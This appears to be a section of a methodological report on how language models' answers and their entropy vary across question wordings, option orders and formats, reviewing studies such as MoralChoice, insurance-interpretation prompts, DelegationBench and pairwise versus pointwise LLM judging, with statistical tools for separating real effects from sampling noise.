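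The scores aren't fully independent. With two possible answers, the pooled entropy can't exceed 1 bit, so the entropy score can't exceed the consistency score. If consistency is 0.5, the average entropy within forms is at most 0.5 bits, so the bottom-right case never reaches the extremes of both scores. For example, a model that splits 90–10 on one form and 40–60 on another has a consistency of 0.79 and an average entropy of 0.72 bits.

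### Which forms to include and how to weight them

Scherrer and colleagues used six question forms, made from three templates and two listing orders, and weighted them equally. They note that a natural set of weights would require a model of how users phrase questions, so they leave the choice to the analyst and warn that different weights can lead to different conclusions.

The effect can be large. Take the model that splits 90–10 on one form and 10–90 on another, and suppose the officer adds eight near-copies of the first form. With equal weights, the pooled split becomes 82–18 and the between-form uncertainty falls from 0.53 to 0.21 bits, although the model hasn't changed. She could avoid this by giving each group of near-copies the weight of one form. If she knows which forms her staff will use, she could instead weight each one by how often they use it, so that the result describes the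 uncertainty in the foundation's own use of the model.

Some changes to a prompt barely affect the answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* also tested six changes to spacing and punctuation. In one of its two runs, these raised the entropy by an average of 0.02 nats, while paraphrasing raised it by 1.01. A researcher who tested only spacing and punctuation could have concluded that the form of the question hardly mattered. The effect of paraphrasing varied widely and was largest where the fixed prompt had produced the least varied answers. For example, Qwen2.5 7B's entropy on the most important problem rose from 1.26 to 2.92 nats.

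When the forms have equal weight, the between-form part also can't exceed $\log_2$ of the number of forms, which is 1 bit for two forms. This limit restricts rankings but not choices between two options, which have at most 1 bit of entropy anyway. A ranking of four applications can have 4.58 bits of entropy, and differences between two forms could account for at most 1 bit of that.

Kweon, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition for LLM-based Recommendation*, applied the same split to ranked lists of films. They used five prompts per user, which could differ in wording and in the order of the films. They estimated the probabilities of whole rankings from the probability of each film coming first. Among the 5% of users with the most uncertainty within prompts, differences between prompts accounted for 19% of total uncertainty in Llama 3 8B and 48% in Gemma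 7B. This share was smaller in larger models and grew with the number of films to rank. Kweon and colleagues suggest that it grew because a longer list can be shown in many more orders.

An analyst may also want to divide the between-form part among its causes, such as wording and option order, but these can interact. Suppose a model always chooses the first option under one wording and the second under another. Each wording gives a 50–50 split when averaged over orders, and so does each order when averaged over wordings. Neither cause appears to matter alone, but together they determine every answer. Lee and colleagues faced a similar problem with ambiguous phrases, whose meanings can depend on each other. In their example, a man in a suit walks into a bank, and if he is a robber, the bank is not a riverbank. They use *Shapley values*, which average each phrase's contribution over every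 sequence in which the phrases could be clarified. The contributions always add up to the whole between-form part. In the wording and order example, this method would attribute half of the uncertainty to each cause.

### Telling a real difference from chance

With few replies per form, the between-form part comes out too high. Suppose a model splits 50–50 on all six forms and the officer takes five replies to each. Five replies can't split evenly, so every form looks lopsided, some towards A and others towards B. For *r* forms, *s* possible answers and *n* replies in total, Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives the approximate excess, which in bits is

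$$\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2n\ln 2}$$

With six forms, two answers and 30 replies, the excess is 0.12 bits. An exact calculation for this case gives 0.14 bits, and the within-form part comes out at 0.83 bits instead of 1. A model whose answers did not depend on the form would therefore have a measured consistency of about 0.86. Collecting ten replies per form instead of five roughly halves the excess.

Bâ's correction subtracts this excess from the estimate. Like the correction for a single entropy, it is unreliable for lopsided splits. If the model chose A in all 30 replies, the measured between-form part would be 0 and the correction would make it −0.12. If the officer had taken ten replies in each of her three formats, she would see about 0.05 bits between formats by chance, even if the format had no effect on the model's choices. Her 0.07 bits would then be weak evidence of any difference.

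A shuffling test, also called a *permutation test*, checks this directly. Suppose the model chooses A in nine of ten replies to one form and in five of ten to another, which gives a between-form uncertainty of 0.15 bits. The officer proceeds as follows:

1. She puts all 20 replies in one pile, which contains 14 A's and 6 B's.
2. She deals them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates the between-form uncertainty.
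3. She repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the result is at least 0.15 bits.

About 14% of the shuffles would reach 0.15 bits, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. With 40 replies to each form and the same percentages, fewer than one shuffle in a thousand would reach it. The test works because, if the form makes no difference, every way of assigning the replies to the forms is equally likely. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses this procedure to compare a model's replies to an original prompt and an altered one, and treats the unshuffled difference as the size of the effect. The effect size matters as well as the test result, because with enough replies even a trivial difference will be statistically significant.

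Passing the test shows that two forms differ, but not why. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested how changes to a prompt affected models' answers on medical triage tasks. Some changes affected answers more than repeating the same prompt did, but no more than ordinary paraphrasing did, so general sensitivity to wording could explain these effects.

The same problem arises when comparing formats. If the officer compares one direct question with one compare question, she can't tell the effect of the format from the effect of the wordings she chose. She needs several wordings in each format, and she should test the difference by shuffling wordings between the formats, keeping the replies to each wording together. Three wordings per format are too few. There are only 20 ways to divide six wordings into two groups of three, and swapping the two groups doesn't change the size of the difference, so at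 least 2 of the 20 always give a difference as large as the observed one. Even if the formats separated perfectly, a difference that large would therefore be expected by chance 10% of the time.

### Epistemic or aleatoric?

Researchers calculate the two parts of uncertainty in the same way but give them opposite names. The confusion over names comes from *deep ensembles*, an older method that trains several copies of a model and compares their predictions. Disagreement between the copies counts as epistemic uncertainty, since they would agree if they had all learned the truth. The average entropy of the copies' individual predictions counts as aleatoric uncertainty.

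Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, keep the model fixed and vary the question, because training several copies of a large language model takes a lot of compute. For "Who is the president of this country?", a second model writes clarifications such as "This country refers to the US". If the answers change with the clarification, the original question was ambiguous, and more knowledge would not have settled it. Hou and colleagues therefore call the uncertainty due to differences between clarifications *aleatoric*. They treat the rest as epistemic, but acknowledge that this departs from the usual definition.

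They tested the method with GPT-3.5 on questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or not. The average between-clarification uncertainty was 0.67 for ambiguous questions and 0.28 for the others. When one question of each kind was compared, the ambiguous one had the higher between-clarification uncertainty 72% of the time, against 55% for the ordinary semantic entropy of the answers. The 72% rose to 90% when they used the clarifications supplied with the dataset instead of generated ones. A question with only one meaning should have a between-clarification uncertainty of zero, so the 0.28 suggests that the measure also picks up other things, such as sensitivity to wording, sampling error or ambiguities that the second model invented.

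*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses paraphrases instead of clarifications and calls the part of the uncertainty that comes from differences between the paraphrases *epistemic*. Because the paraphrases all mean the same thing, the paper attributes any disagreement between the model's answers to the model having learned to respond to particular wordings instead of their meaning. Kweon and colleagues avoid both labels and name the parts after their sources.

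| Work | What changes between forms | Name for the between-form part | Name for the within-form part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Clarifications | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Lee and colleagues | Clarifications of single phrases | Input-induced, or aleatoric | Remaining |
| Cox and colleagues | Paraphrases | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Kweon and colleagues | Prompts for a ranking | Prompt uncertainty | Recommendation uncertainty |

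The names of the first three follow from what they varied. Suppose the officer asks which project would help more people, without saying whether she means this year or over the next twenty. A perfect judge might choose the dental clinic for this year and the flood sensors for the next twenty. The answers differ because her question is ambiguous, and she can remove the disagreement by saying which period she means. "Aleatoric" fits this case in the sense that a better model wouldn't remove the disagreement.

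"Which should we fund?" and "If you had to choose, which would it be?" are two wordings of the same question. If the model answers A to one and B to the other, the officer has nothing to clarify. A better model would give the same answer to both, so "epistemic" is the better label for this uncertainty, even though the model may not be missing any fact about the applications.

A method mislabels uncertainty when it treats ambiguous and factual questions alike. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) uses clarifications that resolve the ambiguity when a question is ambiguous, and simple restatements when it is factual. In both cases, it calls the uncertainty that comes from differences between these versions aleatoric. For factual questions, this is the same kind of disagreement that Cox and colleagues call epistemic.

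A change of format doesn't fit either label neatly. Moving from "Score A from 1 to 5" to "A or B?" doesn't clarify the question, but it isn't a paraphrase either, because the two versions differ slightly in meaning. The terms "between-form" and "within-form" describe what the researcher measured without assuming a cause.

### Does spreading samples over paraphrases help?

Cox and colleagues also tested whether it is better to ask one question many times or several paraphrases a few times each. They ran GPT-3.5 and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on the first 1,000 questions from each of two factual question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They fixed the number of replies per question at 6 or 12 and compared different ways of dividing the replies among paraphrases.

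They measured uncertainty with variance instead of entropy. Their method converts each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings lie close together, and measures how widely the replies spread. Like entropy, the total variance divides exactly into the average variance among replies to the same paraphrase and the variance between the paraphrases' averages. They then checked how often a wrong answer had higher uncertainty than a right one, which would be 50% by chance.

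For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, twelve replies to one paraphrase gave 83.5%, and three replies to each of four paraphrases gave 87.4%. One reply to each of six paraphrases gave 84.9%, at least as good as twelve replies to a single paraphrase, with half as many replies. On Natural Questions, the best division of twelve replies among paraphrases raised the figure from 69.2% to 72.0%. Plain entropy stayed near 54% on that set for every division, so the benefit depended on the uncertainty measure. Raising the temperature could also make uncertainty more informative, but unlike paraphrasing, it made the answers less accurate.

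Cox and colleagues also calculated the share of the total variance that is between paraphrases, which they call the *prompt sensitivity ratio*. Chance differences inflate this ratio too, so a model that ignored the wording would still have a ratio of about $1/n_s$, where $n_s$ is the number of replies per paraphrase, or 16.7% for six replies. On TriviaQA, with two paraphrases and six replies to each, the ratio was 34% for the base version of Llama 2 and 38% for the chat version. They conclude that the training that turns a base model into a chatbot makes it more sensitive to wording.

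The ratio is weak evidence for this conclusion. Its formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, so any question with twelve identical replies gets a ratio of exactly 50%. If the published figures average the ratio over questions, a model that repeats itself more often will have a higher ratio, even if wording doesn't affect its replies. With six paraphrases and two replies to each, the chance level is also 50%, and the two versions scored almost the same, at 52.8% and 53.5%.

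The results for detecting wrong answers are better evidence. On TriviaQA, spreading twelve replies over six paraphrases improved detection from 79.2% to 83.6% for the chat version, but only from 87.5% to 88.1% for the base version. If wording had affected both models equally, the improvements should have been more similar. But the test only works on questions with known answers, so it can't show whether pooling replies across paraphrases gives a better measure of uncertainty about which application to fund.

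### Measuring one source at a time

In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) measure three sources of uncertainty separately instead of dividing a single total. They vary one source at a time and calculate the semantic entropy of the answers. For *input ambiguity*, they ask five paraphrases of the question and take the model's most probable reply to each. For *knowledge gaps*, they ask five versions of the model with slightly different additional training. For *decoding randomness*, they sample five replies to the same prompt. They say the three figures are not parts of one total because the sources interact. For example, an ambiguous prompt can also make repeated replies to it more varied.

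Their input figure differs from the between-form uncertainty even in simple cases. If a model splits 51–49 between answers A and B on one paraphrase and 49–51 on another, its most probable answer changes from A to B. The input figure is therefore 1 bit, while the between-form uncertainty is only about 0.0003 bits. If the splits are 95–5 and 55–45, the most probable answer is A both times, so the input figure is 0, but the between-form uncertainty is 0.17 bits. The input figure measures how often rewording changes the printed answer but, like any measurement at temperature 0, doesn't capture the model's probabilities for each answer.

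The separate figures can still help predict errors. On TriviaQA, the input figure identified wrong answers from Gemma 3 27B better than the decoding figure did (76% against 64%, where 50% is chance), while for Llama 3 8B the decoding figure was slightly better (73% against 71%). On school mathematics problems, neither was much better than chance for Llama, and both were worse than chance for Gemma. Taparia and colleagues suggest that mistakes in mathematics come more from confident but faulty reasoning, which rewording the question or sampling again doesn't reveal.

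Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, separate sensitivity to wording from ambiguity, two things the disputed labels do not clearly distinguish. But their measure of "surface form uncertainty" compares the wording of the original question with that of its paraphrases, not the answers. A model that gave the same answer to every paraphrase could still score high on it. In two of three question sets, the measure was close to chance at identifying questions that models often got wrong, and it reached 61% in the third. Guo and colleagues attribute the weak results to short, clear questions, and accept that their method may not fully separate the sources of uncertainty.

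## How much do answers and their entropy change when the same choice is worded differently?

Scherrer and colleagues developed their consistency and entropy scores for MoralChoice, a survey they gave to 28 language models in May and June 2023. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the survey's scenarios. For example, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses them to measure how often two models make the same choice.

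### The MoralChoice survey

The survey has 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 of them, one action is clearly preferable. For example, a driver sees a pedestrian crossing the street and can either slow down or accelerate. In the other 680, neither action is clearly preferable. In one of these, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help ending her life.

GPT-4 wrote the clear scenarios, and three human annotators checked each of them. For the ambiguous set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write more in the same style. They checked the ambiguity themselves and did not ask the annotators whether one action was clearly better. A firm answer to an "ambiguous" scenario may therefore mean the scenario was less balanced than they intended.

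They put each scenario into three templates:

| Template | Question | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A/B | "Which of the following would you do?" | "Respond solely with A or B" |
| Repeat | "Which of the following would you do?" | Repeat one of the options exactly |
| Compare | "Do you prefer [action 1] over [action 2]?" | "Respond solely with yes or no" |

Each scenario had six question forms, counting both option orders. At temperature 1, each of the 28 models answered every form five times for clear scenarios and ten times for ambiguous ones, giving about 1.7 million replies in total.

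### What the survey found

Most models chose the commonsense action with high probability in the clear scenarios, but most models' pooled answers to the ambiguous ones were widely split. Seven models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2, gave less divided answers, with an average pooled entropy of 0.7 bits. All seven were large for their model family, and all but one were available only through a company's own service.

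GPT-4, the two Claude models and PaLM 2 also tended to prefer the same actions. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave such models leanings that carried over to ambiguous cases, but they didn't test this.

Six of the smallest models were unusually uncertain even in the clear scenarios, for two reasons that pooled entropy alone would not have distinguished. OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 gave fairly consistent answers to any one question form, but their answers changed with the template and the option order. Google's smallest Flan-T5 model and two small BLOOMZ models were uncertain in much the same way on every form.

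The survey's plots label models like the three from OpenAI "inconsistent yet certain", but the word "certain" adds little here. Scherrer and colleagues counted a model as certain if its average entropy within forms was below 0.7 bits, and as inconsistent if its consistency score was below 0.6. The entropy score can't exceed the consistency score, so any model with a consistency below 0.6 also has an entropy below 0.6 bits and counts as certain.

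Most models also had higher entropy on the Compare template than on the other two, in both sets of scenarios, meaning that their replies varied more when the researchers repeated exactly the same question. Always answering "yes" would not produce this result. If the grants officer asks "Do you prefer funding A over B?" and then "Do you prefer funding B over A?", a model that says "yes" every time chooses A under one order and B under the other. This lowers its consistency, but its entropy within each form is 0.

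Scherrer and colleagues speculate that the small OpenAI models are inconsistent between templates because their fine-tuning data may have included more questions like A/B and Repeat than like Compare. They didn't test this, and they don't offer it as an explanation for the higher entropy on Compare.

### Problems with the survey's measurements

The Compare template differs from the others in several ways. It replaces "would you do" with "do you prefer", and a person might prefer one action but admit they would do the other. It also asks for yes or no instead of a letter or a repeated option, and the prompt's general instructions change to match. We can't tell from the survey which of these changes raised the entropy. An A/B question about preferences, or a yes-or-no question about what the model would do, would have helped to separate their effects.

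Another problem is that Scherrer and colleagues recorded a 50–50 split for any form without a valid reply. Suppose a model chooses A in every reply to five forms and refuses every time on the sixth. The pooled split becomes 92–8, with an entropy of 0.41 bits, and the consistency falls to 0.75, even though every valid reply was A.

For most models, about 1% of replies or fewer were invalid, so the effect on their scores should be small, but smaller models had higher rates. In the ambiguous scenarios, text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, one BLOOMZ model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and PaLM 2 refused relatively often, even though the models were told not to. Some of the apparent uncertainty in these models may come from the 50–50 rule.

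The unequal sample sizes also make the two sets of scenarios harder to compare. The earlier figure of 0.86 for an evenly split model's measured consistency assumed five replies per form, as in the clear set. With ten, as in the ambiguous set, it would be about 0.94. The difference would be much smaller for a model that nearly always gave the same answer, as most did in the clear scenarios.

### Nine questions about one insurance claim

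Some US judges and legal scholars have proposed using language models to find out how ordinary people understand the words in a contract. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether the models' answers depend on the wording of the question. They used 138 short insurance cases. In one, a policy covers car accessories, and the question is whether that includes a GPS navigation system damaged in an accident. They asked 15 models about each case in nine ways:

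| Question about the policyholder | Reply that means "covered" | Share of minority judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | Yes | 3% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | Yes | 5% |
| Is he not covered? | No | 8% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | Yes | 8% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | No | 17% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | No | 21% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | Yes | 15% |
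| A. Covered, B. Not covered | A | 14% |
| A. Not covered, B. Covered | B | 8% |

A *minority judgment* is one that goes against the model's majority judgment on the same case. The researchers took each judgment from the probabilities of the reply's first token, so they did not need to sample repeatedly.

All nine questions led to the same judgment in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 cases. GPT-4's judgments were unanimous on 5 cases, split eight to one on 63 and split seven to two on 57. If each question's most probable reply is treated as its only reply, an eight-to-one split gives 0.50 bits of between-form uncertainty and a seven-to-two split gives 0.76 bits. Like Taparia and colleagues' input figure, these figures may overstate the change in the underlying probabilities.

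Some models' answers may not have depended on the case at all. A model that gave the same word to all seven yes-or-no questions and the same letter to both lettered ones would split five to four on every case. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B split five to four on 129 of the 138 cases. It also answered "covered" every time to the plain yes-or-no question, so an officer who asked only that question would have seen no variation.

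Some of the questions are also harder to understand than others. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that even people find "disagree" combined with "not covered" difficult. In one of the nine variants, the larger the share of people who thought a claim was covered, the less the instruction-tuned Llama 70B model favoured "covered". This looks more like a misreading of the question than uncertainty about the policy. Difficult wording doesn't explain all the disagreement, though, because when the four variants that most often produced minority judgments were removed, the remaining five all agreed only 33% of the time.

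Most of the 15 models were small or had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, so the results may not apply to current models. Purushothama and colleagues report that a 2026 follow-up found GPT-5 relatively robust to prompt changes when it reasoned before answering. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes leading models as less sensitive than smaller ones on this legal task, though they can still give implausible answers when asked for a yes or no. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reports that in earlier work on opinion surveys, larger models were generally more robust, but every model was still affected by paraphrasing and option order.

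### Five ways to ask whether an assistant may act

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) provides evidence from newer models. The benchmark is about AI assistants that can delete files, send emails or buy things for a user. Each scenario gives the user's instruction and one proposed action, such as moving a file to the trash after the user has asked for a clean-up. The model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse.

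For 48 scenarios, Pochampally presented this decision to ten models in five ways:

- the original menu of four responses;
- the same menu with the order of the responses balanced across trials;
- a concise version;
- a version written in the style of a policy;
- an open-ended question with no menu.

Each model answered each version of each scenario five times. The main results are the *act rate*, which is the share of answers in which the model chose to act, and how much that rate changed from the original menu.

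Pochampally calls the five versions "formats", but they all ask about one proposed action, so they are all direct questions in this report's terms. The nine insurance questions are also direct questions about one claim, and the three MoralChoice templates are all compare questions. So none of the three studies shows what happens when the same choice is asked as a different type of question, such as compare instead of direct.

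| Model | Largest shift in act rate (points) | Same answer in all five repeats | Agreement between two repeats | Agreement between original and paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.2 | 93.6% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3 | 87.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.3 | 80.1% | 90.1% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.7 | 91.7% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17.1 | 91.0% | 95.4% | 100% |
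| Qwen 3.6 27B | 17.5 | 52.6% | 73.7% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 23.8 | 76.3% | 88.7% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0 | 84.6% | 92.2% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.5 | 68.6% | 84.0% | 81.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.5 | 66.0% | 82.1% | 82.5% |

The models' largest shifts in act rate ranged from 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. The policy-style version caused the largest shift for eight of the ten models. Because an act rate is an average over 48 scenarios, changes in opposite directions can cancel out and leave only a small shift.

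A shift in the act rate also sets a minimum for the between-form uncertainty about whether the model acts. If two equally weighted versions have act rates 52.5 points apart, this uncertainty averages at least 0.21 bits per scenario, and it reaches that minimum when the act rate goes from 76% to 24% in every scenario. For a shift of 4.2 points, the minimum is only about 0.001 bits.

Models that gave steadier answers to repeated questions tended to shift less between versions. The *Spearman correlation*, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.73. One possible reason is that the same change in raw score changes a probability near 50% more than one near 0% or 100%. For example, if a new wording lowers the raw score for "act" by 1 relative to the alternatives, a 50% probability of acting falls to 27%, while a 95% probability falls to 87%.

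The correlation is based on only ten models, several of them closely related, and it has clear exceptions. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers were steadier than GPT-5.6 Luna's across repeats, but they shifted by 30.0 points between versions of a question, compared with 8.3 for Luna. Repeating one version of a question therefore doesn't reliably show how much the answer would change in another version.

Pochampally also reworded 16 of the scenarios while keeping the original menu. Each of the ten models made the same decision on the original and the paraphrase between 81% and 100% of the time, with an average of 89.1%. Answers can also differ when the prompt is unchanged, and two repeats of the same prompt agreed 89.4% of the time on average. The comparison is rough because the repeats cover all 156 scenarios in the benchmark, but it suggests that rewording the scenario added little variation beyond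 what occurs between repeats. Changing how the question presented the possible responses had a larger effect in several models.

The order of the options in the menu also affected the answers. Balancing that order brought every model's answers closer to the votes of three human annotators, although the improvement was close to zero for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

### Studies that found little effect

Some apparent effects of wording come from how researchers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six sets of questions that have correct answers. On one set of science questions, when they scored Gemma 2 by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model checked Gemma's written answers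 against the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

Misread answers are unlikely to explain the insurance results. Purushothama and colleagues read all 1,242 replies from a Llama 70B model and found only 14 that might not match one of the choices offered. Misreading is a more serious problem for the open-ended questions in *DelegationBench*, where two other models sorted the replies into the four responses. One of these models was from the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra. When Pochampally used only the other model, Terra's act rate on these questions rose from 57.9% to 67.5%.

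Individual answers can also change while accuracy stays stable. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, at least one template turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Many of these changes cancel out in the average accuracy. A change from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy, and accuracy can't be measured for the foundation's choice between applications A and B, which has no correct answer.

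*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested rewording on choices more like the foundation's, in which models had to decide whether to attend first to a living subject or to an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrased 285 prompts, instructed to keep every fact and both options in their original order. Two judges checked the paraphrases, and 262 passed. None of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put the living subject first. The paper notes that this does not rule out an effect from other kinds of rewording. Like the act rate, its measure is an average, so changes in individual choices could cancel out.

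Wording may also matter less when the prompt settles the answer. Pochampally gave three models written rules that determined the correct decision, and the models' accuracy stayed between 97.0% and 98.8% when the facts were paraphrased. In MoralChoice, however, models were about as consistent in the clear scenarios as in the ambiguous ones, so a choice that seems obvious to people can still depend on the wording, at least in models from 2023.

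## Is a model more decisive when it compares two options than when it judges each alone?

People can put a higher price on one gamble and still choose another. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and later to bid for each bet separately. In each pair, one bet offered a likely but small win and the other an unlikely but large one. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give an example from the experiments:

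- a 97% chance to win $4, otherwise lose $1;
- a 31% chance to win $16, otherwise lose $1.50.

Both bets are worth about $3.90 on average. People who chose the likely win often bid more for the large one.

In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose a near-certain win of 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 points all three times. He bid 400 points for the near-certain bet each time, but 500, 650 and 550 for the other. His choices never varied and his bids varied little, so repeating either question alone would not have shown that his bids contradicted his choices.

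Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who bid start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the bet's other features. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the size of the prize influences them less.

*Procedure invariance* is the assumption that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attribute preference reversals mainly to a failure of this assumption, and especially to people overpricing unlikely bets with large prizes. *The Construction of Preference* concludes more broadly that people often construct a preference while answering instead of reporting one they already had. Reversals also occur outside gambles. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), people tended to choose the earlier of two payments but put a higher value on the later one.

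If procedure invariance held for a language model, the application with the higher score would also win the comparison. The model could still be much more decisive in one format than the other, because the same preference can produce a 65–35 split in one and a 95–5 split in the other.

### When noise looks like a reversal

Random variation in answers can produce apparent reversals even if the underlying preference never changes. In the earlier example of the grants officer, the model chose application A over B 95% of the time when it compared them. When it scored them separately, A scored higher 42% of the time, B scored higher 12% of the time, and the two tied the rest of the time. If she takes one comparison and one pair of scores, the model will choose A but score B higher about 11% of the time, and choose B but score A higher about 2% of the time. Because most of the reversals go in the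 same direction, they look like a systematic effect, even though both formats favour A.

A researcher can check for a real reversal by collecting many answers in each format and seeing whether the majority changes. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to individual people. If someone has a stable preference and the noise is symmetric, the preferred option should win more than half the time in both formats, though not equally often.

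The condition doesn't carry over to averages. Suppose the officer has many pairs that each contain a cheap project and an expensive one:

| | Cheap project wins comparison | Cheap project wins on scores |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of pairs | 95% | 55% |
| 40% of pairs | 45% | 5% |
| All pairs | 75% | 35% |

Within each group of pairs, the model favours the same project whether it compares the two or scores each alone, even though overall it appears to prefer cheap projects when it compares and expensive ones when it scores.

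O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to more than 700 experiments on human choices between safer and riskier options. People looked more cautious when choosing than when stating values in 70–80% of the experiments, but 80–90% of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences. Some experiments had collected choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a stronger test. Under specific assumptions about the noise, this test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Choosing made people more cautious in only about half the groups. The human evidence therefore supports a difference between the two methods, but not a general rule about which one makes people more cautious.

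*PriceBench* (2026) tests how models choose between offers when booking for a customer. Changing the layout, adding a customer persona or asking for reasoning changed how sharply six models chose, but not which way they leaned. The models were always choosing between offers, so the result doesn't show whether they would lean the same way if they scored each offer alone.

### Ties that hide a difference

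In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored individual chatbot responses from 0 to 100 and then compared the same responses in 7,000 pairs. The scores tied in 59.8% of pairs. When comparing the responses, GPT-5 could answer "tie" but did so only 3.9% of the time.

The most informative cases are the 3,662 pairs that tied on the model's scores although the reference scores favoured one response. When the model compared the two responses directly, it chose one in 97.9% of these pairs and was right on 78.5%. Guessing would have been right about half the time. Accuracy also rose with the size of the difference, from 66.3% for small differences to 94.1% for large ones. So in most of these pairs, the model could detect a difference that its separate scores didn't show.

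The scale offered 101 scores, but GPT-5 used only about 20 of them. Suppose a judge would score two responses 86 and 84 using the full scale. If it uses only multiples of five, both get 85. This tie might look like indecision, but it comes from using so few of the available scores.

Scoring each response several times can recover some of the lost detail. If one response gets 85 every time and another sometimes gets 80, their averages will differ. In a test on 500 prompts with several responses each, the highest score was tied 99% of the time when the model scored each response once. Averaging five scores per response reduced this to 29%. But accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking a tie often didn't identify the best response.

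The comparison prompt instructed the model to choose unless the responses were "truly indistinguishable", while the scoring prompt had no instruction about ties. This could also explain why the model rarely answered "tie" in the comparisons, but not why its choices were usually right.

Comparing two options helped GPT-5 separate tied pairs, but combining several comparisons could still lead to a worse choice than scoring each option alone. In a smaller test, GPT-5 had to find the best of four responses to each of 40 prompts. Selecting by score achieved 79.8% of the possible improvement over a random pick, while comparing every pair achieved 68.6%. GPT-4.1 mini also did better with scores on 100 prompts, at 26.2% against 12.3%.

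### Differences that shouldn't matter

A comparison can also produce a winner when the options are equally good. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, asked four open models to judge only whether responses followed formatting instructions. Both responses in each pair followed all the instructions, but one was more assertive, wordy or flattering.

| Model | Ties when compared | Ties when scored separately |
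|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The models could answer "tie" in the comparisons, and a tie was always the correct answer, but they still picked a winner in at least 92% of cases. GPT-5 picked a winner at a similar rate on the pairs that really differed. The comparison is rough because the prompts and models differ, but it suggests that how often a model picks a winner doesn't show whether the options differ.

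In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues tested whether style could reverse a preference. They recorded which of two chatbot responses a model preferred, then rewrote the losing response in one of the three styles, with instructions to leave its facts and figures unchanged, and asked again. The model switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when it compared the two directly, but only 9% of the time when it scored them separately.

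A difference in tone is easy to detect when the model compares two responses, and it may decide a close case, whereas a model scoring a single response has no other tone to compare. Scores may also be more stable because the scale is coarse, which is also why they often tie. A small effect of style may not be enough to move a response from 5 to 6. The officer can't tell from the stability alone whether style didn't affect the model's judgment or the scale was too coarse to show the effect.

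Another test suggests that separate scoring did more than hide small effects. Tripathi and colleagues took a response that broke one or two formatting instructions and made it more assertive. The two larger models became much worse at identifying the better response in comparisons, but their accuracy with separate scores stayed about the same. A coarse scale can therefore be adequate when the real difference is large and the distraction is small.

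### Contradictory answers with high confidence

Forced comparisons can produce firm answers that contradict each other. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to choose which of two passages was more relevant to a search query, and could not call a tie. Human assessors had rated one passage higher in every pair, and each model judged the pair in both orders.

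Swapping the order of the two options changed which one the model chose in 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the model and the set of queries. In about three quarters of the pairs where the choice changed, the model's token confidence was above 95% in both orders.

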